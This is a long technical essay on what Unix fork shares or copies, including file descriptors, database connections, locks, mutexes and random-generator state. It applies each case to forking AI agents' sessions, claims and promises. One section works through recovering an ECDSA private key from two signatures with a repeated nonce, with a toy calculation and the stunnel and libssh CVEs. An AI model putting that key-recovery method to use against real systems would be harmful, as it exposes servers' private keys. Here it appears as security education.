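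The framework could cut the context back to just before the false sentence and let the model write the rest again. That removes the sentence's influence from the context, but it also discards everything the agent has learned since. Keeping the tool results would save some of this, since a list of available speakers is still accurate. But the agent chose its searches while the false sentence was in its context, so the results may have gaps.

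It takes less work to leave the old text alone and add a correction at the end, such as "You are now one of two agents on this task." This also lets the server reuse its cache. But the model then has to apply the correction to every earlier conclusion that depended on the old sentence, and it may miss some. These conclusions are harder to find than uses of the process ID in code, which a programmer can search for, because a conversation has no record of which sentences depend on which.

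For facts that a fork will change, glibc's eventual solution is probably the better model. The agent would look the fact up when it matters instead of relying on the stored note, so it would check the calendar before moving the room booking. This works well for the date and the room, but less well for who holds the booking, because both agents use the same calendar account and would see the same name.

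## File descriptors: separate handles on one shared connection

Two agents that use one calendar account have separate memories but see the same bookings. Similarly, after a Unix fork, the parent and child have separate file descriptors, but these normally refer to the same open file descriptions, which are records in the kernel. The child can close its own descriptors without closing the parent's.

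### Descriptor, open file description and file

A process's file descriptors 0, 1 and 2 normally stand for input, output and error messages, so the first file a program opens usually gets number 3. Kerrisk (2025) describes three levels behind that number in *Linux/UNIX System Programming*.

| Level | How many there are | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| File descriptor | a separate table of them for each process | flags for this one handle; a reference to an open file description |
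| Open file description | one for each time a process opens the file | the current position; whether the file is open for reading or writing; status flags; a reference to the file |
| File | one | the data, and facts about the file such as its size |

Fork copies only the table of descriptors. A call to `open` creates a new open file description, whereas a fork shares the existing one, according to CUHK's *File descriptor*, a university teaching page. Suppose the file `letters` contains "abcdefgh":

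```c
int fd = open("letters", O_RDONLY);
read(fd, buf, 3);        /* the parent gets "abc" */
if (fork() == 0)
    read(fd, buf, 3);    /* the child gets "def" */
```

The child gets "def" because the parent's read moved the shared position from 0 to 3. The child's read then moves it to 6, so the parent's next read returns "gh" and the parent never gets "def". If each process had opened the file itself, each would have had its own position, and the child would have read "abc".

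Sharing the file position fixed the overwritten output of early Unix, but sharing the rest of the record can cause unexpected behavior. According to the Linux manual, parent and child also share the status flags. If the child sets the shared input so that reads return immediately when no data is waiting, the parent's reads do the same, even though its code hasn't changed. Some file locks also belong to the shared record.

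### Two processes on one network connection

A program uses a network connection through a socket, which has a descriptor just as a file does. A socket has no position, but it has one stream of outgoing bytes and one of incoming bytes. After a fork, both processes write to the same outgoing stream and take bytes from the same incoming stream. The server at the other end still records only one client.

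Suppose the parent queries a shop's database for the price of item 12 while the child queries it for the number of item 40 in stock. If one process sends its query in several pieces, the other's query may land in the middle, and the server receives nonsense. A worse failure can occur when both queries arrive whole. The server answers them in order, sending the price, 20, and then the stock count, 6. If the child reads first, it takes the 20 and records 20 of item 40 in stock, and no error appears anywhere.

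Encryption makes the fault show up sooner. In TLS (often still called SSL), the standard encryption for network connections, each side counts the messages it sends and uses the count to protect them. The counter is in the process's private memory, so fork copies it, while the connection is shared. If the next message is number 7, the parent sends it and advances its own counter to 8. The child's counter is still at 7, so the child also sends its next message as number 7. The server expects number 8, so its check fails and it ends the connection.

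*Detecting libpq connections improperly shared via fork()* (Farina, 2012) described both outcomes to the developers of the PostgreSQL database. Farina worked at Heroku, a cloud hosting company whose customers used PostgreSQL through a library called libpq. Without SSL, many customers didn't notice the sharing until they got an error that looked like one query jammed into another. Customers using SSL got error messages almost immediately, but couldn't understand them.

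The usual cause was a web server such as Unicorn (for Ruby) or gunicorn (for Python), which can load an application once and then fork several workers from it. If the application connects to its database while it loads, every worker inherits that connection. Customers who asked about strange SSL errors were generally first asked whether they used one of these servers, and the answer was almost always yes.

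By then, PostgreSQL's manual had contained a warning for three years that forking with open libpq connections "can lead to unpredictable results" (Momjian, 2009). Many of the people affected had probably never read it, since they used a web framework several layers above libpq.

Farina wanted libpq to detect the mistake itself. Andres Freund, another PostgreSQL developer, suggested storing the process ID when a program connects and comparing it with the current one before each use. Tom Lane, one of the project's lead developers, doubted that calling `getpid` so often would be fast enough. Freund replied that with glibc it needed no system call. That was true at the time, but only because glibc cached the process ID, and its developers later removed the cache as unsafe. Lane's other objection still applies. He pointed out that the check would not detect several threads using one connection,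 a mistake he thought was at least as common.

### Reconnecting after the fork

SQLAlchemy is a Python toolkit that keeps a pool of open database connections for reuse. Its official documentation page, *Connection Pooling*, advises against ever sharing pooled connections with a forked process. It recommends that the child call `engine.dispose(close=False)` as it starts, so that the child abandons the inherited connections and opens its own. The page also gives code for Freund's check, which treats a connection that belongs to another process ID as broken, so the pool replaces it.

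`close=False` protects the parent. If the child only closed its descriptor, the parent's would still work. But a database library normally sends the server a goodbye message over the shared connection first, and the server then ends the session, which the parent is still using. A programmer complained about this in *libpq enhancement for multi-process application*. His child processes didn't need a permanent connection, but closing the inherited one in a child would destroy the parent's.

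It can also happen without an explicit close, because many programs close their connections automatically when they exit. In a 2012 report to the project behind PHP, a web programming language, a user found that his database connection failed whenever a child process ended. He suspected the shared connection, and the only fix he found was to turn off PHP's reuse of old connections and open new ones after forking. For such cases, Lane suggested that one of the two processes could stop using the connection without closing it. This leaks a little memory and an open socket, which matters only if it happens many times in a long-lived process.

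Heroku recommends disconnecting before the fork. For Resque, a Ruby program that forks a worker for each job, the main process closes its connection before forking, and the worker opens its own afterwards. The worker inherits no connection, but the parent loses its session. The programmer with the libpq complaint called this "awful" because his main process used the database constantly and forked only occasionally. SQLAlchemy's method suits him better because the parent keeps its connection.

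### Descriptors inherited by accident

A developer can at least see a database connection in the code. Other descriptors reach a child without anyone having thought about them.

A pipe is a one-way channel in which one process writes and another reads until the kernel reports the end of the data, which it does only when no process has the write end open. Suppose a program starts a sorting command and sends it lines through a pipe, while another of the program's threads forks a child for an unrelated job. The child inherits the write end. The program closes its own copy and waits for the result, but the sorting command keeps waiting for more input because the child's copy is still open. Neither can continue until the child exits.

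Accidental inheritance can also expose data. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, not at each read. If a backup program with administrator rights opens the password file and then starts a helper under an ordinary account, the helper can read the file through an inherited descriptor, even though it couldn't open it directly.

The older protection is a flag called `FD_CLOEXEC`, or close-on-exec. According to The Open Group's *fcntl*, the kernel closes a descriptor with this flag when the process successfully calls exec. Setting the flag in a second call after opening a file can be too late, because another thread may fork and exec between the two calls. `open` therefore accepts an option that sets the flag as it opens the file. A proposed code change, *bugfix*, repairs a similar gap in a function that deliberately passes a socket to a new program. The function removed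 the flag in the parent just before forking, so a child started by another thread at that moment could get the socket as well. The new version removes the flag in the intended child instead.

Close-on-exec does nothing for a child that never calls exec, such as a web server's worker. The newer flag, `FD_CLOFORK`, covers this case because it takes effect at the fork. *Define close-on-fork flag* (Karstens, 2020) proposed adding it to POSIX. Karstens wrote that, in hindsight, it would have been better to close every descriptor at a fork and let programs list the exceptions, but he saw no way to do that now without breaking existing software.

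A contributor who signs as kre replied "Nonsense" and argued that threads caused the whole problem, because without them processes would share descriptors only on purpose. He has a point about inheriting descriptors by default, since shells depend on it to connect commands through pipes. But Farina's customers ran into trouble without a second thread. Their applications opened a connection before the server forked, so the workers shared it without anyone having decided that they should.

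Even `FD_CLOFORK` would only have changed how those applications failed. The kernel would have closed the descriptor in the worker, but the worker's memory would still have contained libpq's record of a connection on, say, descriptor 5. The next file the worker opened might then have received number 5, and libpq would have sent its queries to that file. The application also has to drop its own record, as SQLAlchemy's `dispose` does.

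Linux developers objected to the flag. Viro (2020) searched the FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD source code for it, found it in none of them, and asked why Linux should add it. A month later another developer rejected the Linux patches "and the entire concept", and Brauner (2020) agreed. As of February 2026, the Linux manual page for fork doesn't mention the flag among the exceptions.

Solaris had the flag before POSIX did. FreeBSD, NetBSD and DragonFlyBSD have since adopted it, and FreeBSD's *Add manpages for O_CLOFORK flag and others* documents it for version 15.0. The original text of POSIX.1-2024 followed Solaris's behavior at the time and preserved the flag across exec. A program could therefore unexpectedly start with the flag set on its standard output, and its children would then have no output. Guenther (2024), in *FD_CLOFORK should not be preserved across exec*, objected to this on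 behalf of OpenBSD and expected security problems in existing programs. Solaris and the three BSDs that adopted the flag now clear it on exec, and the standard's maintainers approved a correction in September 2025 to require this.

### Sessions an agent has open

BunshinFork, Huang and colleagues' tool for copying whole containers, restores connections between programs in the same container, such as a browser and a server, in each copy. Every copy has a private network, so they can all use the same addresses and port numbers without conflict. BunshinFork closes connections to outside services, and each copy opens its own. Huang and colleagues explain that a remote server can't safely treat several copies as one endpoint, because it would be unclear which copy owned the connection or in what order its messages belonged, and an operation with outside effects might run again.

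In the tests with WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the shop and its database ran in the same container as the browser. Forking the container therefore gave each agent its own shop and its own connection to it. An ordinary fork of the browser would have left both browsers connected to one shop, even with the shop on the same machine. Forking is safe here because the copy includes both ends of the connection, but most services that agents use in practice can't go into the container.

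An agent's browser session shows why a closed connection isn't always enough. Suppose an agent is choosing train tickets on a public website when a developer forks its conversation but not its browser. Both agents now control the same tab. One reads the list of Friday trains, the other switches the page to Saturday, and the first then clicks the third train in the list and gets a Saturday ticket. The page is like the shared position in "abcdefgh", and giving each agent its own tab would solve this part of the problem.

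If the developer forks the whole container instead, there are two browsers, and each opens a new connection to the railway's website. But both have a copy of the login cookie, a piece of text that the website uses to recognise a visitor. Both send the same cookie, so the website continues one session for both, with a single basket of tickets. For a separate session, the new agent would have to discard the cookie and log in again. BunshinFork's rule covers the connection but not the cookie, because the cookie is data in the browser's memory or files.

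Some agents use a tool server, a separate program that offers them functions such as database searches. Suppose an agent has loaded a table of sales there and limited it to March before it is forked. If both copies keep using the same session identifier, one may switch the table to April while the other is adding up March. Request identifiers can clash too. If the program that sends the agent's requests has numbered them up to 18, both copies will send a number 19, and the server or the client may match an answer to the wrong request. As in the TLS fault, the counter is copied but the session is shared. A new session, with its own identifier and numbering, avoids both problems, though the agent then has to reload the table.

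When one process reads bytes from a shared socket, the other can't read them, but a message in a chat thread with a person normally stays there after an agent reads it. Suppose one agent asks, "Shall I cancel the hotel?" and the other asks, "Shall I book the later train?" If the person answers "yes", both agents see it, and each may take it as permission for its own plan. The person probably thinks there is only one agent, since both write under the same name.

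Opening a second thread for the new agent would separate the answers, but this works only if the person learns that there are two agents, because the same person reads both threads. Someone who mentioned a food allergy before the fork will reasonably expect either agent to have that information. If they mention a second allergy after the fork, only one agent will get that message.

### What reconnecting loses

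A drawback of reconnecting is that the new session lacks the useful state the server holds for the old one. A database session may include a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all), locks on rows, temporary tables and prepared statements (queries the server has already analysed). SQLAlchemy doesn't support carrying an unfinished transaction into another process.

The child can rebuild some of this with only a loss of time. It can prepare its queries again and refill a temporary table, provided the program still has the data or can get it again. An agent can reload the sales table and set the filter to March if its context records those steps.

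The unfinished transaction is a harder case, but sharing the connection wouldn't solve it. If the parent has reserved the last seat on a train inside a transaction, a shared connection lets either process confirm or cancel the reservation before the other has finished with it. Without the shared connection, the child loses access to the transaction, but it could never have used that access safely on its own. The parent can keep the session and finish the transaction, or a developer can wait to fork until the transaction ends.

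If the child needs the session, the parent can hand it over. Farina mentioned programs that fork and pass the connection to exactly one child, and Lane thought people might well be doing this without trouble, as long as the parent never used the connection again. Agents could follow the same rule. A developer who forks the ticket-buying agent to explore a different route could leave the basket with the original and give the copy a fresh login, or do the reverse.

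### The account behind the connection

With separate connections, two processes no longer share an open file description, but they still use the same file. If each opens `letters` and writes three letters at the start, one overwrites the other's work because each process has its own position in the file.

Workers that reconnect can reach the database's connection limit. Heroku notes that the server then rejects new connections. By default, an SQLAlchemy pool keeps up to five connections and can open ten more when the program is busy. Four workers that each create their own pool, as advised, could therefore open 60 connections. If the database allows 40, some requests will fail, even though no two workers share a connection.

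Two agents with separate logins to one mailbox have a similar problem. When one opens a message, the mail service marks it as read. If the other checks only for unread mail, it misses the message even though its own connection is working.

How a fork affects a spending limit depends on where the limit is stored. Suppose an agent may spend €500 and has spent €200 when a developer forks it. If the bank enforces the limit on the account, the two agents together can spend only the remaining €300. But if the only limit is a line in the context that reads "€300 left", the fork copies that line. Each agent may then spend €300, bringing the total to €800. New connections don't prevent this, because both agents are obeying the limit as written. The developer has to divide the €300 between them or put the limit somewhere that both agents must check before they pay.

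## Locks, threads and unfinished work

A lock lets only one holder at a time use a resource, so a developer can't divide it between two agents as they could divide €300. After a fork, it therefore matters whether the parent, the child, both or neither holds the lock. On Unix, this depends on the type of lock.

| Lock held at the fork | Where the record of it is | Holder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
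| Process-owned file lock | in the kernel, under the process | the parent only |
| File lock on an open file description | in the kernel, under that description | both, and either can release it |
| Process-shared mutex | in memory that several processes share | not the child |
| Ordinary mutex | in private memory, which fork copies | the parent holds the original; any use of the child's copy is undefined |

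### Locks on files

Suppose a payroll program locks part of a file while it updates a salary, and forks before releasing the lock. The child doesn't inherit the lock if it is a traditional Unix file lock, according to Linux man-pages' *fcntl_locking(2)*. If the child tries to take the lock, the kernel refuses or makes it wait, as with any other process. When the parent ends, the kernel releases the lock.

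The child can still damage the file, because these locks are normally advisory, meaning the kernel doesn't stop a process from writing without the lock. If the program uses a variable to record that it has the lock, the child gets a copy of that variable and may write to the file at the same time as the parent. Oracle's *Process Forking and Locks* advises the child to close the file and reopen it, which also gives the child its own position in the file.

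A process also loses all its process-owned locks on a file when it closes any descriptor for that file, even one that a library opened briefly without the programmer's knowledge. Linux therefore added locks that belong to the open file description, and POSIX.1-2024 adopted them. After a fork, the parent and child share any such lock. It keeps other programs out but doesn't stop the parent and child from using the file at the same time, and if the child unlocks the file, the parent loses the lock too. If neither unlocks it, the lock lasts until the last descriptor for that description closes, so a forgotten child can keep the file locked long after its parent has ended.

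### Defect 1112

Until recently, POSIX had no clear rule for who owns a mutex after a fork. Riegel reported the gap in January 2017 to the Austin Group, which maintains the standard. The group filed his report, *mutex/rwlock ownership after fork is unclear*, as Defect 1112.

Riegel, who worked at Red Hat, started with mutexes shared by several processes. A mutex is meant to have one owner, so a fork shouldn't give it two, and he saw no reason to prefer the child over the parent as the owner.

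Ordinary mutexes were harder, because each process has its own copy after the fork. The child could in principle own its copy, but some types of mutex store the ID of the thread that locked them, and the child's thread may have a different ID. The system would have to keep a list of all locked mutexes so that it could correct the ID in each one, which Riegel considered impractical.

He offered three possible rules:

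- **R1:** any use of the locked mutex in the child is undefined, so the standard promises nothing about the result.
- **R2:** the same, except that the child may set up an ordinary mutex afresh.
- **R3:** the parent continues to hold the mutex.

R3 sounds natural but can fail in the child's copy. If the parent unlocks its own mutex and ends, the child has a mutex whose recorded owner no longer exists. The system may later give that owner's ID to a new thread in the child, which would then appear to own a mutex it never locked. Riegel preferred R1.

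Geoff Clare of the Austin Group replied the next day that R1 had been the standard's intended meaning all along. He also found a loophole. The standard restricted what the child could do until it called exec, but didn't require the call to succeed. A program could call exec on the root directory, which would fail, and then continue without the restrictions.

The group accepted new wording in June 2018, and the current edition includes it. Under it, a child doesn't hold a process-shared mutex that its parent had locked, and any operation in the child on an ordinary one has undefined behavior. This applies even to single-threaded programs, where a programmer might reasonably expect the child to be able to unlock a mutex locked before the fork. Riegel noted that some applications seemed to rely on more than the standard had ever guaranteed.

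### How a missing thread causes a deadlock

The best-known fork deadlock involves the memory allocator, the part of the C library that gives a program memory when it calls `malloc`. The allocator keeps a list of free pieces of memory and uses a mutex so that only one thread changes the list at a time. Suppose a program has two threads, A and B:

1. Thread B calls `malloc`, which locks the mutex and starts to change the list.
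2. Thread A calls fork before B has finished.
3. The kernel copies the memory, including the locked mutex and the half-changed list, but it copies only thread A.
4. In the parent, B finishes and unlocks the mutex. The child's copy stays locked.
5. In the child, A calls `malloc` and waits for the mutex.

The wait never ends because, as Red Hat (2022) explains, there is "no thread left to unlock it".

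The deadlock depends on timing, so a short test will probably miss it. If B holds the mutex for a thousandth of the time and the program forks 100 times a day, a child will hang about once every ten days.

Even with the mutex forced open, the list may still be half-changed, and the allocator might then give the same memory to two parts of the program. R2 has this weakness too, because a fresh mutex doesn't repair the data it protects.

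On most Linux systems this exact case shouldn't occur, because glibc's fork resets the allocator's locks. A Red Hat Bugzilla entry quotes the glibc manual on this point. But glibc can't reset a mutex in the application or in another library, such as one that writes log messages.

### Restricting the child, or preparing for the fork

POSIX's main remedy is to let the child of a multithreaded process call only async-signal-safe functions until it has successfully called exec. These are functions that a program can safely call from a signal handler, which is code that runs when a signal arrives. A handler has much the same problem as the child, because a signal can interrupt a thread in the middle of `malloc`, and the interrupted code can't release its lock until the handler has finished.

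The permitted functions include `dup2`, which copies a file descriptor, and `execve`, a form of exec, but not `malloc`. A shell's child needs little more than that to redirect its output and start a command, but a web server's worker can hardly function without allocating memory. The rule effectively stops a threaded program from using fork to run more of its own code in parallel, and The Open Group recommends creating another thread instead. Python has also moved away from fork as its default way to start workers.

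Another remedy, `pthread_atfork`, was meant to let the child do more. A library uses it to register one function that runs in the parent just before each fork's copy and two that run afterward, one in each process. The allocator's first function would wait for B to finish with the list, then lock the mutex. During the copy, the list would be complete and thread A would hold the mutex. Since A exists in both processes, it could then unlock the mutex in each.

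The last step breaks POSIX's own rule that the child may call only async-signal-safe functions, because the functions that unlock mutexes aren't async-signal-safe. A proposal to the Austin Group was meant to make this danger more prominent, since the warning was hard to find in the standard's background notes.

Even without that rule, every library with a mutex would have to take part. Each would have to initialise the libraries it depends on before registering its own functions, according to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *PTHREAD_ATFORK(3P)*. The child would also have to recreate any threads it needs. The Linux manual page, reproduced in Karlosoft's *Manual of pthread_atfork(3)*, describes the task as "generally too difficult to be practicable". In 2014 somebody asked the Austin Group for a way to unregister these functions when a program unloads a library. Eric Blake, one of the group's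 managers, questioned why anyone would extend an "already broken-by-design interface".

### Copying every thread

The Austin Group also considered `forkall`, a call that would copy every thread, and rejected it. `forkall` would have prevented the allocator deadlock, because B would exist in the child, finish with the list and unlock the mutex. But it would also have copied every other operation in progress. If a thread was waiting to read from a network connection, two threads would then be waiting for the same data. If a thread was about to send a command to a printer, both copies would send it. The parent would have to stop such threads before the fork.

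Tools for copying agents' sandboxes have revived the idea on a larger scale. Both BunshinFork, from Huang and colleagues, and the system from Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA copy all the threads in a container. BunshinFork briefly freezes the container and records the state of its threads and locks, so any thread holding a lock is copied along with that lock.

Copying the whole container also resolves much of the objection to `forkall`, because the copy includes both ends of any internal connection. Outside connections don't survive in BunshinFork's copies, so a copied thread that was waiting for an outside reply has to handle a broken connection.

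*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does roughly what `pthread_atfork` was designed to do. Before it takes a snapshot, Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish and holds back new ones. Forks start from these snapshots, so a new sandbox contains no half-finished tool call. This is practical because every tool call goes through Planarian, so the tools don't have to register anything.

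The drawback is that a snapshot may be delayed. If an agent is running a twenty-minute test, the snapshot can't start until the test ends. In experiments on system-administration, software-operations and database tasks, taking snapshots and rolling back added only 1% to 3% to the completion time, partly because much of this work happened while the agent was waiting for the language model.

An agent can have unfinished work even when no tool is running. It may have claimed a ticket an hour ago or promised someone a report for this afternoon.

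### A ticket that one agent has claimed

The kernel records which process holds a file lock, but a bug tracker usually records only which account holds a ticket. Both copies of a forked agent normally share an account, so the ticket doesn't show which copy holds it.

Suppose an agent assigns ticket 88 to itself as `repair-bot`, and a developer then forks the agent. If the developer does nothing else, both agents hold the ticket, much as two processes hold a lock on an open file description. Other workers leave the ticket alone, but one agent may close it while the other is still testing a better repair.

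Leaving the ticket with the parent avoids this. The child can try a different repair, but only the parent can change the ticket. The framework has to tell the child this, and preferably enforce it, because the child can ignore an instruction in its context, just as a process can ignore an advisory file lock. Planarian enforces a similar but stricter rule. If a remote service can't create a separate branch of its data for the new sandbox, Planarian doesn't let that sandbox use its connection to the service, so the child can't even read the ticket.

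The kernel releases a process's file locks when the process ends, but a ticket tracker doesn't normally release an agent's tickets when the agent stops. If the developer keeps the child's repair and shuts down the parent, somebody has to reassign the parent's ticket to the child. Otherwise the ticket stays assigned to the parent, and nobody is allowed to finish it.

If the claim lapses at the fork, the ticket returns to the queue and the agents have to claim it again. If the tracker accepts only one claim, only one worker will hold the ticket, but that may be a third worker who takes it while both agents have half-finished repairs.

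A lapse is also dangerous if the old holder doesn't learn of it. NFS, a system for using files on another machine, has had this problem. By default, an NFS server may treat a client as gone if it receives nothing from that client for more than 90 seconds. Before Linux 3.12, a client could lose a lock and regain it without detecting the loss, although another process might have changed the file in between. Now, if a process continues as if it still had the lock, its reads and writes fail until it closes and reopens the file. A tracker could similarly reject any update that relies on an expired claim.

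### A tool call that awaits its answer

Suppose the agent has asked a data service for last year's sales, and the developer forks it before the answer arrives. Under POSIX, a child process doesn't inherit its parent's unfinished background input or output. By that rule, only the parent agent would get the answer, and the child's context would end with a request and no result. The framework would have to fill the gap, for example with a note that the parent is waiting for the figures.

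It would be better to give both agents the answer, since the framework can copy the sales figures into two contexts without depriving either agent of them. If the call lapses instead, the agents lose only the time the query took. An exclusive lock can't be copied this way because it is useless once it has a second holder.

Sharing is less safe if the call places an order for 40 chairs. Both agents can receive the confirmation, but if it doesn't arrive, each may order again, so only one agent should be responsible for following up. Letting the call lapse would be worst, because the supplier may have accepted the order without either agent knowing.

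### A report promised for five o'clock

At two o'clock the agent tells a user, "I'll send you the report by five." The developer forks it at three.

Under the POSIX rule for timers, only the parent would keep the deadline, so the user would get one report, provided the parent is still running at five. But a developer who forks an agent to compare two approaches may well shut down the parent at four, and then no report would arrive. If both agents keep the promise, the user gets two reports, which may give different figures because the agents have worked separately since three.

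If an agent lets a promise lapse, it has broken the promise and the user gets nothing, whereas a lapsed file lock at least makes the file available to another process. A process can also give up its own lock at any time, but only the user can release an agent from a promise.

### Keeping claims outside the context

A framework can apply these rules only if it has a record of what the agent has claimed, and a sentence in a conversation is a poor record. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Amazon that keeps some claims, covering the directories where the agent may write, in a separate record that the agent can't change. A forked agent gets the conversation up to the chosen point, but its permissions can't be wider than the original's. A sentence in the copied conversation such as "I may write to the payments folder" gives the new agent no access.

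L3M's rule limits what each agent may do, but a forked agent's permissions can still be as wide as its parent's. The rule doesn't determine which of the two should send the report.

A similar record could list tickets and promises, each held by one agent. The parent would keep every entry unless the developer transferred it. The framework should make each transfer atomic, so that it takes effect completely or not at all. Otherwise a crash halfway through could leave an entry with two holders or none. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves, for its own model of an agent system, that a restart never leaves such an update partly applied.

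### Only the first branch to commit succeeds

In February 2026, Wang and Zheng proposed a way to fork without choosing a holder in advance. A developer creates several "branch contexts" from one parent, each with its own view of the files and its own group of processes. While the branches exist, the parent is frozen and can't change its files. The first branch to commit has its changes applied to the parent's files in one step. Its siblings then become invalid, and any that tries to commit gets the error `ESTALE`. A branch can also abort, which discards its changes and leaves its siblings running.

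Suppose three branches try different repairs for ticket 88. The second passes its tests at 14:10 and commits. The third is ready at 14:12, but its commit fails because the second has already committed. The parent's folder never contains a mixture of two repairs. The parent is frozen because its own edits could otherwise conflict with those of the winning branch.

In the full design, the winner can also take over the parent's process ID, so the two appear as one continuous process to the program that started the parent. This requires a new Linux system call, `branch()`, which Wang and Zheng hadn't yet built. They had built the file system, BranchFS, which created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 or 10,000 files, and committed a 1 MB change in 2.1 milliseconds.

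Because the first repair to pass its tests may not be the best, Wang and Zheng's software library has another mode that runs all the candidates and commits the highest-scoring one. In either mode, BranchFS can't combine useful work from two branches.

Freezing the parent agent until one of its branches commits causes trouble if the parent has promised a report by five. If the branches are still working at ten past, the promise still stands but the parent can't act on it. The mutex in the deadlocked child is similar, because it is still locked but the thread that holds it can't release it.

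The rule doesn't cover claims on outside services or promises to outsiders. Wang and Zheng's prototype isolates only files, and they acknowledge that abandoning a branch doesn't undo its network messages. Suppose one branch writes to a customer, "We'll refund the delivery charge", while another writes, "We'll send a new parcel on Thursday." Once the second branch commits, the first gets an error if it tries to commit, but the customer has both messages and will reasonably expect both the refund and the parcel.

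Wang and Zheng suggest that future versions could hold back a branch's outside actions until it commits, and discard the actions of branches that lose. That would have stopped the refund message. It would also work for a final report, but not for a question whose answer the branch needs. If a branch asks the customer for an order number and the system holds the message back, the branch will wait for a reply to a question the customer hasn't received.

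Some services could help enforce the rule. A bug tracker could accept a ticket claim from only one branch, and some databases can give each branch its own version of the data. Wu and colleagues conclude from tests of saving and restoring agents that such help is necessary. Neither saving before an outside action nor saving after it is enough to keep the agent's state consistent with the outside world.

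A customer can't keep a separate version of the conversation for each branch, so somebody has to read what the discarded branch wrote and either pay the refund or ask the customer to accept the parcel instead.

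## Random numbers and secrets: how forked processes repeated nonces

After a fork, parent and child each have their own random number generator, but both generators start from the same state, so they produce the same numbers. This problem differs from the trouble that a file, a lock or a customer's inbox can cause, which happens because both copies use the same one.

### The same state gives the same numbers

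Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which computes each output by applying a fixed rule to its stored state. A toy generator might multiply its state by 21, add 7 and keep the last two digits. Starting from 28, it produces 95, then 2, then 49. If a process forks while the state is 28, the parent and child both produce 95, 2 and 49 as their next three numbers.

A cryptographic generator has a much larger state and a rule that outsiders can't reverse, but fork copies its state just as exactly. *Random fork-safety*, a wiki page from the makers of the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, calls the result a "cryptographic disaster".

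Repeating a number can do more harm than choosing a predictable one. Some encryption methods combine a secret key with a nonce to make a stream of digits, which the sender adds to the message. Suppose the stream is 492 and the sender adds digit by digit, dropping any carries. The message 315 becomes 707. If the sender reuses the key and nonce, the stream is the same, so the message 816 becomes 208. An eavesdropper who knows the first message can subtract it from 707, digit by digit, to get the stream, then subtract the stream from 208 to read the second message.

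With such a method, the sender can number the messages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Anyone can guess the next nonce, but without the key they can't compute the stream it produces.

### Two signatures with one nonce

Digital signatures are less forgiving. A server signs data with a private key to prove its identity, and anyone who gets the key can impersonate the server. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the server needs a new secret random number, k, for each signature. It computes a second number, r, from k, and then

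s = (z + r·d)/k mod n

Here d is the private key, z is a hash of the message, and n is a large public number. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. The signature consists of r and s.

Someone who sees one signature knows z, r, s and n, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. A second signature with a new k adds an equation and another unknown. If the server reuses k, r is also the same, and the second signature adds an equation but no unknown:

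s₁·k = z₁ + r·d
s₂·k = z₂ + r·d

Subtracting the second line from the first removes d and leaves k·(s₁ − s₂) = z₁ − z₂. Therefore

k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod n
d = (s₁·k − z₁)/r mod n

Take n = 19, d = 7 and k = 5, and simply assume that r is 3. The two messages have the hashes 4 and 10. Dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 4 here, because 5·4 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 1. The server computes:

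- s₁ = (4 + 3·7)/5 = 25/5 = 5
- s₂ = (10 + 3·7)/5 = 31/5. The remainder of 31 is 12, and 12·4 = 48 leaves 10, so s₂ = 10.

The attacker now works from public numbers alone:

- k = (4 − 10)/(5 − 10) = 6/5 = 6·4 = 24, which leaves 5.
- d = (5·5 − 4)/3 = 21/3 = 7.

In common versions of ECDSA, n has about 78 digits, but the attacker's calculation still takes only a few steps. DSA, an older method, has the same weakness.

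An attacker who guesses k in ECDSA can also use the last formula to compute d from a single signature. When k is repeated, the attacker doesn't have to guess anything, so the attack works even if the generator's state was perfectly unpredictable before the fork. Anyone can tell which two signatures to compare because they have the same r.

### stunnel: a process for each connection

stunnel adds TLS encryption to programs that don't have their own. In one of its modes, it forks a child for every incoming connection. In March 2014, Aris Adamantiadis disclosed that two of these children could draw the same random numbers. The flaw is listed as CVE-2014-0016, in the public catalogue of security flaws.

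Adamantiadis explains how this happened in *OpenSSL and LibreSSL PRNG, what's different?* The main stunnel process set up OpenSSL's generator once, and each child inherited a copy of the generator's state, which OpenSSL called the pool. To give each child different random bytes, OpenSSL mixed the process ID into the pool whenever a program requested some. But after a child ended, the kernel could eventually give its ID to a new child, which started from the same inherited pool.

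OpenSSL also mixed in the time at the start of each TLS connection, but only in whole seconds, so two children could draw the same numbers only if they had the same process ID within the same second. This is very unlikely on a system that assigns IDs in order, because the system would have to go through the whole range, often about 32,768 IDs, in a second. It is more likely on a system that picks IDs at random, as OpenBSD did. If a server forks a child for each of 100 very short connections in a second, and the system picks each ID at random from 32,768, there are 4,950 pairs of children, and the chance that at least one pair shares an ID is about 14%.

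Adamantiadis wrote a program that could detect such a match, but he couldn't extract a private key from OpenSSL. Just before making an ECDSA signature, OpenSSL mixed the hash of the message into the pool, so two children with the same pool but different messages got different values of k. LibreSSL, a version of OpenSSL, had dropped this step. The attack worked on it in a laboratory test after he made the process ID constant.

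The official advisory, *Private key leak via weak OpenSSL PRNG handling with FORK threading* (Adamantiadis and Trojnara), lists stunnel 2.00 to 4.56 as affected, but only in fork mode and with ECDSA or DSA keys. The OpenSSL library also had to be older than version 0.9.8j or running in FIPS mode, which follows a US government standard and lacked the extra step. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 2.6 out of 10. Users could upgrade to 4.57 or rebuild stunnel so that it didn't fork.

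*CVE-2014-0016 stunnel* (Sidhpurwala, 2014) records that Red Hat's versions of stunnel were already safe because they handled connections with threads. Threads share memory and use the same generator, so each draw advances the state for all of them.

libssh, a library for secure remote login, had much the same flaw, CVE-2014-0017. OpenSSL added only the process ID to the copied state, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2014-0017 libssh* (2014), so two successive children of a server could repeat each other's numbers and might leak its key. libssh fixed this in version 0.6.3 and also credited OpenSSL's signing code with greatly reducing the danger.

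A program can avoid this danger by computing k from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random. George Barwood proposed this in 1997, and the signature method Ed25519 later adopted the idea. Two forked children that sign different messages get different values of k even if their random number generators are in the same state. If they sign the same message, they produce the same signature twice. Both differences in the formula for k are then zero, so an attacker learns nothing new.

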